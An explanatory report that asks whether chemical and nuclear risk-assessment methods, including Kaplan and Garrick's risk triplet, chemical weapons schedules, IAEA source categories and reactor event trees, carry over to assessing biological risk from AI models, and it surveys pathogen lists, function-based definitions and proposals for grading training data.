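# Do risk-assessment methods for chemical and nuclear threats work for AI-enabled biological risk?

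## What is being assessed, and why biology is grouped with chemical and nuclear threats

A biological risk assessment of an AI model is a judgement about how much the model changes the chance or scale of deliberate or accidental harm from a disease-causing organism or a toxin. AI companies make these assessments before they release a model, and governments make or commission their own. The result is often stated in a single word. Many assessors group biological threats with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (together called CBRN) and borrow methods that engineers and security analysts first built for those other threats.

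In June 2026, Anthropic rated the remaining catastrophic risk that its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 would help someone produce novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) quotes this rating alongside OpenAI's ratings of its own models' biological capability, which rose from "medium" for GPT-4.5 to "high" for GPT-5 within six months. Reviewers on company boards and in ministries then have to decide whether to believe such ratings.

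Anthropic's "low" describes a risk and OpenAI's "high" describes a capability, so the two words are not on the same scale. Both could be correct about the same model if it knows a great deal of biology and good safeguards prevent people from misusing that knowledge. Neither word has a unit. As *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) points out, a qualitative assessment generally ends in an adjective, while a quantitative one computes the probabilities and consequences of particular failures. The reviewer therefore needs to know which probabilities and consequences the adjective is based on, and whether anyone calculated them.

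### Hazard, risk and the triplet

The vocabulary for this comes largely from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which takes many of its examples from nuclear power. A hazard is a source of danger, and it exists whether or not anyone gets hurt. Risk includes the likelihood that the danger turns into harm. In the paper's example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is very risky in a rowboat but not in a liner. Kaplan and Garrick expressed the relation roughly as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, and concluded that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. For an AI model, the safeguards include the company's own controls on what the model will answer, as well as outside measures such as vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

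To state a risk in full, Kaplan and Garrick ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The three answers form a triplet of scenario, probability and consequence, and the risk is the complete list of triplets:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence and prefer "probability and consequence", because multiplying can make a frequent small loss look the same as a rare large one. Suppose a commuter's bus is five minutes late one morning in five, and one morning in a hundred it does not come at all and she loses 100 minutes. Without the probabilities, this describes only the hazard. Multiplying each probability by its delay gives one minute for both scenarios (0.2 × 5 and 0.01 × 100), but on the morning of an exam she would not mind them equally. Kaplan and Garrick would instead draw a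 curve showing the chance of losing at least a given amount, which for the commuter is 21 percent for five minutes or more and 1 percent for 100 minutes. The worst biological scenarios are rare and enormous, and an average does not show this.

Somebody can always object that the list is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added a last row, "other", for everything nobody had thought of, so that the analyst has to assign it a probability. They also separated frequency, which comes from repeated trials, from probability, which is a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. The commuter can count late buses, but nobody has a series of AI-assisted biological attacks to count, so the probability in a biological assessment is a degree of belief that depends on what the assessor knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox contained a rattlesnake.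 He would have said that reaching in wasn't risky, because he didn't know the snake was there. Similarly, a company that has tested a model for months and an outsider who has read only the summary may hold different probabilities without either being mistaken, and the outsider can address this by asking for the evidence.

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, applied the triplet to AI and biology. He paired each scenario without AI with one in which the attacker also uses an AI tool. AI raises the risk if it increases the probability or the consequence without reducing the other enough to cancel the increase. Walsh then illustrated the comparison with notional numbers. For the probabilities, he used experts' scores for written answers in an OpenAI experiment, in which some participants had a chatbot and the internet and others had only the internet. The answers covered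 five stages of a plan, and he multiplied the scores for the five stages together. For the consequence, he assumed 100,000 deaths. The average probability was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it, which gives 500 and 1,700 expected deaths respectively.

This estimate is very unreliable, and Walsh offered it only as an exercise. Writing a good plan is different from carrying it out, and the death toll is a placeholder. Multiplying also magnifies small differences, since an improvement of about 28 percent at each of five stages more than triples the product. Walsh also notes that the OpenAI team found no statistically significant difference between its two groups. But readers can see these weaknesses because the estimate states its scenario, probability and consequence, whereas a rating of "low" alone would give them nothing specific to dispute.

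### Two kinds of AI system

The "AI tool" in the twin scenario could be either of two kinds. One is a general-purpose model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learns from text and other material on a wide range of subjects and answers in ordinary language. Biologists can use one to bring together scattered literature, explain a method, or work out why an experiment failed. These models can now do much more than look things up. In an Anthropic exercise on beneficial uses of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, pairs of generalist biologists used the models to design laboratory protocols. Expert graders judged the designs as good as those of specialist teams, or better, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. One task took a pair about sixteen hours, and the graders thought it could have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

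A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs molecules. The best-known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), its developers trained it on about 200,000 experimentally determined protein structures. Two of the developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AI-generated biological designs, whether useful or harmful, still have to be made and tested before anyone knows whether they work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

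The two kinds of system may also help different people. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought more than 50 specialists together in Washington. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) records that several of them thought general-purpose models could lower barriers for a wide range of users, while others worried more about specialised tools expanding what already capable groups can do. Some participants doubted that anyone could yet say how fast either would happen, since biology depends so much on practical skill and on experiments that vary between laboratories.

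We can therefore learn little about one kind of system from an assessment of the other. The National Academies committee, for instance, examined tools trained on biological data and excluded general chatbots, so its conclusions can't be used to judge a chatbot. The committee did consider chatbots as a future front end for biological tools, a combination that is harder to classify. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues now count five categories of AI system with biological uses, including agents that plan research and laboratories that run experiments without a person at the bench. A reviewer needs to know whether the assessors tested a model alone or connected to other tools.

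### How four threats became one category in AI policy

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad US order on AI safety. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that could seriously endanger security. Its first example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Section 4.4, whose title also names CBRN threats, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce them. But most of the section's work concerns biology. Its opening sentence sets out "a particular focus on biological weapons", and its other main tasks, a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity and a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, are solely about biology.

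Something similar happened at the Department of Homeland Security. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which handles chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, completed the evaluation in April 2024 and published it in June. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that the president had asked about all four, but her staff concentrated on chemistry and biology. She said AI-driven innovation was further along in those two fields, and some AI models already contained chemical and biological formulas. The Department of Energy, which specialises in radiological and nuclear threats, was writing a separate, classified report.

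Callahan's reasons concern the maturity of the technology and the division of labour between departments, and leave open whether one assessment method would have worked for all four threats. Her office offered less on method. It recommended that the government create evaluation standards for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", but FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reported that it was unclear from the document what that would involve.

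President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Trump's own order on advanced AI, signed in June 2026, centres on cybersecurity and has agencies use models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered". Federal policy on biology has meanwhile moved toward laboratories and suppliers. The White House issued a policy on high-risk life-sciences research in July 2026 and another on screening DNA orders in November. The screening policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

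Companies kept using the CBRN category after the order ended, though they differ on which threats to group together. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 keeps all four together, whereas the policy that Anthropic proposed to governments a month later names only biological weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. In their own testing, Anthropic and Meta both use a combined category of chemical and biological weapons. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a Meta model released with open weights, shows the effect of this grouping. The capability tests it describes are mostly in biology, but it concludes that release is "unlikely to lead to additional risk of catastrophic outcomes", including an outcome that Meta defines as the spread of both biological and chemical weapons. A reviewer could accept that conclusion for biological weapons and still ask what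 evidence supports it for chemical weapons.

### What the four threats have in common

There are sound reasons for the grouping. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons could all kill thousands of people, according to Congress's audit office, GAO (2024). UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also links three of them by obliging every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, although the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, covers biology alone. The same officials often deal with all four. In December 2018, Congress created a Homeland Security office from the functions of earlier offices, and it supplies training, equipment and detection for all four.

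These arguments support a common office and perhaps a common budget, but they do not show that a technique for estimating the probability of a reactor accident will give a meaningful probability for a biological attack. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting thought that the "one-size-fits-all" governance traditional for weapons of mass destruction was poorly suited to AI's effects on both novices and experts. The National Academies describe other features of biology that cause difficulty. Many kinds of dangerous pathogens already exist in nature. Some of those that states once developed as weapons, such as anthrax, do not readily pass from person to person, while others arguably could. The experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous are often the ones scientists need to develop countermeasures.

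A common method would give governments comparable numbers when they divide money between threats. The risk triplet could serve as one because it contains no physics, chemistry or biology, and so applies to a bus as well as to a reactor. The difficulty lies in finding the data to fill it in. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied one formula, the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, to AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI-assisted biological attacks. They could calibrate it for cyberattacks, with wide uncertainty and many assumed values. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number, and they produced a list of missing evidence instead. Cyberattacks are outside CBRN, so this is only an analogy, but it illustrates how a formula can carry over easily to a field that lacks the data to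 use it.

How well reactor and chemical methods work in biology depends on the part of the assessment. The assessor first defines the hazard, then estimates how likely and how bad each scenario would be. The next steps are to measure uplift, which is what the AI adds to what people could already do, and to set a threshold at which the developer or the government must act. Finally, someone other than the assessor checks the result.

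## Defining the hazard: lists and quantities in chemistry and nuclear safety, function in biology

A risk assessor first has to decide what counts as dangerous. In chemistry and nuclear safety, international bodies have already settled much of this by publishing lists of chemicals and figures for dangerous amounts of material. Governments also publish lists of pathogens, but a pathogen's name and the size of a sample indicate much less about the harm it could do. The definition an assessor chooses limits the rest of the assessment. For instance, if a company checks whether its model refuses questions about the organisms on a government list, the result covers only those organisms.

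### Chemistry: purposes, lists and lethal doses

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether its members comply. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. This definition covers many ordinary substances. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War.

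Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the general purpose criterion. It applies whether or not the treaty lists the chemical.

The treaty's three schedules have a narrower purpose, which is to identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. According to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 is mainly for chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential to become weapons, and little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make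 in such quantities. The toxicity criterion weakens with each schedule, from properties that "would" enable someone to use a chemical as a weapon in Schedule 1 to "could" in Schedule 2 and "might" in Schedule 3. None of the three versions includes a number. UK government (2016) guidance describes the order of the schedules as roughly based on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare.

Chemical structure makes these lists easier to write. One reason to add a chemical to Schedule 1 is that its structure closely resembles that of a chemical already on it and it has, or is expected to have, comparable properties. Some entries cover every member of a family of related structures, so the schedules can include compounds that nobody has yet made.

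Toxicologists can then measure how poisonous a particular chemical is, usually by its median lethal dose, or LD50, which is the amount per kilogram of body weight that kills half of a group of test animals. A chemical with an LD50 of 1 milligram per kilogram is ten times as toxic by this measure as one with an LD50 of 10. Doubling the stock of a chemical doubles the number of lethal doses in it. The LD50 varies with the species and the route of exposure, and people differ in age and health, but it still gives an assessor a reasonable idea of what amount is worrying.

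### Nuclear and radiological hazards: amounts of material

Nuclear safeguards depend even more on quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programmes to check that states do not divert material from them to weapons. A nuclear explosive needs a minimum amount of certain materials, so the agency defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the possibility of making an explosive cannot be ruled out. Inspectors compare what a facility has declared with what they find there, and they can judge the size of any discrepancy against that quantity.

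Other radioactive materials cannot produce a nuclear explosion but can injure people who come near them, and regulators classify them separately. Hungary's nuclear regulator, HAEA, for example, has one table for nuclear materials and another for radioactive sources. Hospitals, factories and laboratories worldwide use such sources, and their activity (the amount of radioactivity in them) varies by many orders of magnitude. Activity alone is a poor guide to danger, because the same activity of two materials can do very different amounts of harm.

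The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005) assigns a source a provisional category based on the ratio A/D. A is the activity of the source, and D is a published danger value for that material, defined as the activity that could cause severe injury if the source were out of control. D accounts for both people being near the unshielded source and the material getting into their bodies.

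| Category | Ratio A/D |
|---|---|
| 1 (most dangerous) | 1,000 or more |
| 2 | 10 to just under 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 to just under 10 |
| 4 | 0.01 to just under 1 |
| 5 (least dangerous) | Below 0.01, but above the level exempt from control |

Suppose a notional source has an activity of 100 units and its material has a danger value of 2 units.

$$\frac{A}{D} = \frac{100}{2} = 50$$

The source contains 50 times the dangerous amount, so it falls in Category 2. If the material had a danger value of 200 units, the ratio would be 0.5 and the same activity would fall in Category 4. A regulator can also add the ratios of sources found in the same storeroom. Two sources with ratios of 6 and 7 are each in Category 3, but together they can be treated as one source with a ratio of 13, which is in Category 2.

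The method relies on judgement as well as arithmetic. After calculating the ratio, the regulator considers the material's physical and chemical form, its shielding, how people use it and the history of accidents. The IAEA moves some types of source from Category 2 to Category 1 on these grounds. It acknowledges that this step is "necessarily subjective" and that the category boundaries also rest largely on international consensus. It advises against subdividing the five categories because that would imply more precision than the method has.

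The IAEA calls this a "risk based" ranking, but it uses "risk" broadly, to include hazard and danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a category mainly describes a hazard. The danger value is calculated for a source that is already out of control, and the ratio doesn't include the probability that someone will lose, steal or damage the source. Two identical sources have the same ratio even if one is in a guarded vault and the other in an unlocked shed.

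### What changes when the agent is alive

A radioactive source weakens with time, and a stock of a chemical does not grow by itself. But bacteria reproduce, and so do viruses inside a host's cells. Ten doublings make a population about a thousand times larger, so a sample that starts a thousand times smaller than another is only ten doublings behind. An assessor who weighed a sample accurately could still know little about the harm it could do, because that depends on what happens after the first exposure, including whether the infection spreads. Microbiologists do measure the dose that infects half of a group of animals, and the starting amount matters more when an organism does not spread between people. But nobody could add up such doses across a freezer to assign it a category, as the IAEA's method allows for a storeroom.

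The danger also depends on the host. Casadevall, Fang and Pirofski (2011), in *Microbial Virulence as an Emergent Property*, argue that virulence, the capacity to harm a host, emerges from the interaction between microbe and host and is not a fixed property of the microbe. They mention a fungus that has driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction and another that was then destroying North American bats. Neither fungus had a known history with these animals, which had no effective defence against it. An assessor could have learned very little about the danger from a sample of either fungus alone. Virulence can also vary between hosts of the same species. Developers of medicines made from live bacteria have to look for genes linked to virulence, but *Live Biotherapeutic Products, A Road Map for Safety Assessment* cautions that the degree of virulence may depend on the host's physiology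 and immune status.

Immunity and treatment can change a hazard from one country to the next. The United States regards foot-and-mouth disease as a top bioterrorist threat because its cattle are highly vulnerable and an outbreak would cost it a great deal, according to *Strengthening Biosecurity in Iraq*. In Iraq the disease is endemic, and the country has built a strong veterinary and vaccination programme to cope with repeated outbreaks, so the two governments could correctly rate the same virus differently. Iraqi officials started their own national list from American, European and other lists, but those reflected conditions in the places where they were written. Antidotes can treat chemical poisoning too, but a chemical's LD50 does not depend on a country's vaccination programme.

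### Pathogen lists and their blind spots

Governments still need lists, because naming an organism gives police and prosecutors a more definite rule to enforce than a general phrase such as "dangerous microbe" would. In the United States, anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a pathogen or toxin on the federal select agent list has to register, as Batalis (2024) explains in *Anticipating Biological Risk*. Separate guidance sorts microorganisms into risk groups and describes the laboratory precautions for handling them. Yet Batalis finds "no comprehensive understanding of what exactly is considered a risk", and thinks this makes it harder to set priorities and test safeguards.

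Lists also depend on experience, which has been a poor guide to which viruses are dangerous. In *Is pathogen prediction possible?*, the microbiologist Casadevall (2025) recalls learning at medical school around 1980 that retroviruses did not cause disease in humans and that coronaviruses caused at most a cold. Within about a year doctors had linked a retrovirus to adult leukaemia, and the first cases of the HIV pandemic soon followed. Three coronaviruses have since caused deadly outbreaks, one of them a pandemic. Casadevall still thinks that probabilistic prediction is difficult but not impossible.

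*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) compares reliance on a short list to searching under a lamppost. Restrictions make listed agents harder to obtain, although these agents also occur in nature. But the great majority of microbial threats are unlisted. Zika, for example, became a potential pandemic threat with little warning from experts. Strict rules may also slow research on listed agents that would help protect people from them. For AI assessment, this means a developer can show that its model handles every listed organism safely without having tested it on most of the ways biology could be dangerous.

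### Sequence and function

Comparing genetic sequences, an obvious alternative, is an unreliable way to predict similarity in behaviour, even though genes contribute so much to what an organism does. For example, a change to one of the 146 building blocks in one chain of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, causes sickle-cell disease. A protein in the roots of bean plants differs from haemoglobin at most positions, yet it folds into much the same shape and also binds oxygen. Someone who compared only the sequences could judge the harmful version of haemoglobin to be almost normal and miss the relationship with the bean protein.

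Dangerous organisms raise the same difficulty. Researchers label some sequences virulence factors because a pathogen needs them to survive in its host, although they do not damage the host. The same types of sequence occur in harmless microbes. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* (2024) describes them as false positives that appear regularly in software searches for virulence. The paper also concludes that, after 50 years of research, scientists still cannot calculate or predict how severe a disease will be.

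AI makes this more pressing because a biological AI model can propose a sequence that has never existed. The sequence will not be on any list of organisms, and comparing it with known sequences may reveal little about what it does. Until someone makes and tests it, it is not yet a hazard in the sense that a chemist or a radiation inspector would recognise.

### Toxins, which sit closer to chemistry

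Toxins are poisonous chemicals that living organisms produce, so they belong to both fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both prohibit them as weapons, and Schedule 1 of the former lists two by name. Once separated from the organism, a toxin does not multiply, so the amount stays the same or declines, and the measures for other chemicals work. Toxicologists can determine its median lethal dose, and an inspector can ask whether the amount a laboratory holds is reasonable for its research.

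Chemical methods fit toxins imperfectly. Many toxins are proteins encoded by an organism's genes, so the uncertainty about sequence and function also applies to a newly designed toxin. But a laboratory could settle its toxicity by measuring the dose that causes harm, which would not be enough to settle the danger of a new virus. An assessor can therefore use chemical methods for a toxin but would need different methods for the living organism that makes it. The combined "chemical and biological" category that Anthropic and Meta use is easiest to defend for toxins. If most of the evidence for a "biological" rating comes from tests on toxins, a reviewer should hesitate to apply the rating to contagious disease.

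### How far the contrast with nuclear weapons goes

In their August 2026 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues identify four ways the common analogy between biological threats and nuclear weapons fails.

The first difference in the report is that nuclear weapons have physical chokepoints. They need specialised materials that are expensive and difficult to produce, and production leaves traces that other countries can detect and sometimes act on to interrupt it. Biology has no clear equivalent of an enrichment plant, since many agents exist in nature and the equipment has ordinary uses. The second is that treaties and inspections distinguish nuclear power from nuclear weapons, while vaccine and cancer researchers use the same tools and techniques that someone could use to cause harm. The third is that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped to keep the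 number of nuclear powers to nine, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system or inspectorate. Finally, governments have kept nuclear weapons to themselves, with little pressure to profit from them, whereas private companies lead both AI and biotechnology and compete hard.

The report adds that US law classifies certain nuclear information as soon as it is created, but has no such rule for the output of a biological AI model.

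This is persuasive about nuclear weapons, but they are only one part of CBRN. Chemistry is also thoroughly dual-use. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out that industry worldwide handles toxic chemicals for legitimate purposes. Schedule 3 exists largely because some chemicals with a military history are also major commercial products. Chemical inspectors have no single chokepoint either. The UK guidance explains that even plants making unscheduled organic chemicals are subject to inspection, because their equipment is so versatile. Radioactive sources are also in everyday civil use, which is why the IAEA needed a method for ranking them. Even keeping civil nuclear material separate from weapons takes constant work, and the IAEA inspects that material because it could be diverted.

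Chemical lists also miss new compounds. In November 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add new families of chemicals to Schedule 1, including the Novichok nerve agents. These were the first additions since the treaty came into force more than two decades earlier, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to add Novichok agents to list*. The change took effect on June 7, 2020 (OPCW, 2019), more than two years after attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury, England. The general purpose criterion already banned the use of these agents as weapons, but the duty to declare them and admit inspectors came only with the listing.

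AI may widen this gap. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by OPCW's scientific advisers, says AI tools could help the organisation anticipate threats that its schedules may not explicitly cover. It also warns that people could misuse the same tools to design toxic chemicals with less time and expertise. A reviewer of a chemical assessment should therefore also ask about unlisted compounds.

Biology therefore differs from chemistry only in degree on dual use, commercial pressure and outdated lists, but the degree matters. A chemist can often make a sensible guess about a new compound from its structure and test its toxicity, while a biologist cannot predict severity from a sequence with similar confidence. The lack of biological inspectors is political and governments could change it, but it leaves assessors without the declared stocks that chemical and nuclear analysts can consult. Pathogens'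 ability to multiply is a difference in kind. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues raise it when they compare biology with cyberattacks, but it separates pathogens just as clearly from chemicals and radioactive materials.

The general purpose criterion is the part of the chemical approach that carries over most easily to biology. The Biological Weapons Convention already has a similar test, banning agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. This kind of test works as law because a court or an inspector can examine what someone was doing, but a chatbot developer usually sees only a request. A vaccine researcher and someone who means harm might use identical wording to ask how a virus causes disease.

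### Defining biological danger by function

Some biologists want to assess threats by function instead of by organism. *Categorizing Sequences of Concern by Function* (2022) describes a move away from a "bad microbe" model, in which officials judge a threat by the pathogen it comes from, toward one that focuses on the particular sequences that contribute to harm. The newer model has a reasonable basis, because complex traits such as the ability to cause disease still depend on specific sequences, and an organism will lose the trait if certain ones are inactive.

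*Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* (2023) goes further and calls on governments to draw up a standard, official list of these sequences with approved descriptions of their functions. The list would give laboratories and developers a common reference, but like other lists, it could be incomplete. The paper acknowledges that nobody can know whether researchers have found all the sequences that enable a microbe to cause disease, even for the well-studied pathogens on existing lists.

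A more cautious proposal keeps the lists of organisms and extends them. *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* (2023) recommends that officials add functionally equivalent pathogens, which act in the same way as listed ones but have different names, such as a bacterium that causes a disease similar to anthrax but belongs to a different species from the anthrax bacterium. Officials would also record why each organism is on or off the list, which would make it easier to recognise others that meet the same criteria. They would have to do this carefully, because explaining why a function is dangerous could give someone a harmful idea.

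The paper would apply functional equivalence only to whole organisms, because it can be difficult or impossible to show that one genetic element is necessary or sufficient for an effect. This seriously limits its use in assessing AI, since biological AI models often produce a single protein or a stretch of DNA. Even a correct description of function leaves out how severe the disease would be in a particular population and how likely it is that anyone could turn the sequence into a working organism. It also does not measure the strength of an effect, so an assessor who knows only that two sequences help a microbe evade the immune system cannot tell whether one does so slightly better than the other or a hundred times better.

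### Grading the data instead

Another approach is to classify the data that developers use to train biological AI models. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. The vast majority of biological data would be in BDL-0, with no restrictions. BDL-1 covers data from which a model could learn general patterns in the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. BDL-2 covers data on certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, and BDL-3 covers data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans. BDL-4 covers data on variants whose dangerous traits exceed those of known natural strains.

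The controls would become stricter at each level. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues summarise a closely related proposal in which controls start with registration and rise to government review of results, and researchers can analyse the most sensitive data only inside a secure computing environment. The names of the levels resemble those of the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling organisms, but Bloomfield and colleagues stress that the two systems do not correspond, so BDL-4 data need not come from a level 4 laboratory.

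Some evidence suggests that restricting data affects what a model can do. When the developers of one protein model and one genome model left certain viral data out of training, the models performed worse on tests involving those kinds of virus. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this in support of their main assumption, that data give a model abilities closely related to what the data contain. They also assume that measurements of what viruses do are especially important, because traits such as virulence are hard to predict from genetic information alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well viral variants will do from sequences without such measurements, which is evidence against this second assumption. If models can generalise far enough from ordinary sequence data, the boundaries between the levels would be in the wrong places.

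The levels and the IAEA's categories both have five steps, with boundaries that experts drew by judgement. But the IAEA's boundaries divide up a calculable ratio, A/D, so a source with a ratio of 50 contains ten times as many dangerous amounts as a source with a ratio of 5. BDL-4 data are more worrying than BDL-2 data by an unknown amount. The levels also take benefits into account, which A/D does not. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because scientists need to share the information quickly.

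*BioTIER* (2026) applies a similar idea to what a chatbot will discuss. Under its access policy, developers would remove the most sensitive material from training data and have models refuse questions about it, with an exception for researchers who check that the removal has worked. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could use a middle class of material, and everything else would be open to anyone. Extra restrictions would apply to the most dangerous select agents even for verified scientists, so a system that grades content still includes a list of organisms. A developer can use the grade to decide who should have access, but it doesn't give a reviewer a measure of how much harm an answer would make possible, or of how much of the answer the user could have found elsewhere.

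At present, a level records only what experts expect a dataset to make possible. Experiments could provide better evidence for some of these levels. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest systematically including or excluding a particular dataset and measuring how the model's abilities change. This would show how much each type of data contributes to a test score, but not how much it contributes to disease.

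## Estimating likelihood: from reactor event trees to bioterrorism

Once assessors have decided what counts as dangerous, they need to estimate how likely it is to cause harm. Deliberate biological attacks have been too rare to calculate a rate from past cases. Reactor engineers had the same difficulty in the early 1970s, when the US government wanted to know the probability of a kind of accident that had never happened. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), breaks an accident into smaller events, many of which happen often enough to study. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used PRA to assess bioterrorism. Reviewers and defenders then argued about whether it had worked, and most of their disagreements will come up again when anyone tries to calculate the probability of an AI-assisted attack.

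### How engineers calculate the probability of a reactor accident

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a modern reactor had thousands of safety components, and Rasmussen proposed to calculate probabilities for innumerable chains of component failures and combine them, with the help of faster computers and a growing body of operating data. This produced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as the Rasmussen report. It fills nine volumes and took about 70 person-years of work, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a reference book on industrial safety.

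Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what might happen next. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system, such as the emergency generators, to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Engineers can use fault trees and records of equipment failures to estimate the probability of each branch of the event tree.

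Suppose a notional reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years on average, a frequency of 0.1 per year. The emergency generators then fail to start 1 percent of the time. If they fail, a backup cooling system also fails 10 percent of the time, and the fuel overheats. If that happens, the containment building leaks 5 percent of the time. The tree has three branch points and four paths:

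| Path | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Generators fail, backup cooling works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Both fail, containment holds | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.000095 |
| Both fail, containment leaks | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.000005 |

The four frequencies add up to 0.1, as they should, because every loss of power follows one of the four paths. The worst path has a frequency of five in a million per year, or once in 200,000 years of operation. Nobody could observe so low a frequency directly, but engineers can test generators to help estimate it.

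Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier events on the path having happened. The backup cooling system might fail in 1 percent of ordinary tests. But if a flood has stopped the generators, the same water may have reached the pumps, and the chance of failure could be 50 percent. Replacing 10 percent with 50 percent in the table makes the worst path five times as frequent. The Rasmussen report has one appendix on failures with a shared cause, which engineers call common mode failures, and another on failure data.

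Analysts using PRA also distinguish random variation from lack of knowledge. If the generators have failed 3 times in 300 tests, the best estimate of their failure rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could easily be half or twice that. More tests would narrow the range, but whether the generators start next Tuesday would still be a matter of chance. To account for lack of knowledge, analysts draw a value for each probability from its plausible range, calculate the whole tree, and repeat this many times. The spread of the answers indicates how much the result depends on things they do not know.

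The method's first users overstated what it could do, even for reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over from the Atomic Energy Commission, writes in its own history that limited data made the calculations uncertain, but that the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with unjustified confidence. In 1977 the commission appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis, which praised the methodology but severely criticised other parts of the work. The commission later published NUREG-1150, a set of risk assessments for five American plants, which became one of the models for the bioterrorism assessment.

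### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006

In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats to guide biodefence spending. The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, and completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006. The full document is classified, so most of what the public knows about its method comes from its reviewers and the department's reply to them.

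*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 National Academies review, reports that the department cited NUREG-1150 as a basic reference. Battelle's Richard Denning told the reviewers in August 2006 that translating the approach from reactor accidents to biological terrorism was "in general straightforward". In his slides, which DHS (2008) later released, he mentioned in passing that fault trees had no role. This was an important change, because fault trees in a reactor study link the event tree to records of how often real equipment breaks. Without them the event tree looks the same, but most of its probabilities have to come from another source.

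They came mainly from experts, most of them at Battelle. The assessment covered 28 biological agents and divided an attack into 17 stages. Some stages represented attackers' decisions, and others represented opportunities for the authorities to detect or stop them. Each outcome at each stage had a probability, which could depend on earlier events. The tree for a single agent could in theory have up to 350 million paths, calculated from as few as 5,448 distinct probabilities. Many paths ended early because the attackers failed or the authorities caught them. The largest tree in the department's report had 192,928 scenarios, and another had only 1,184.

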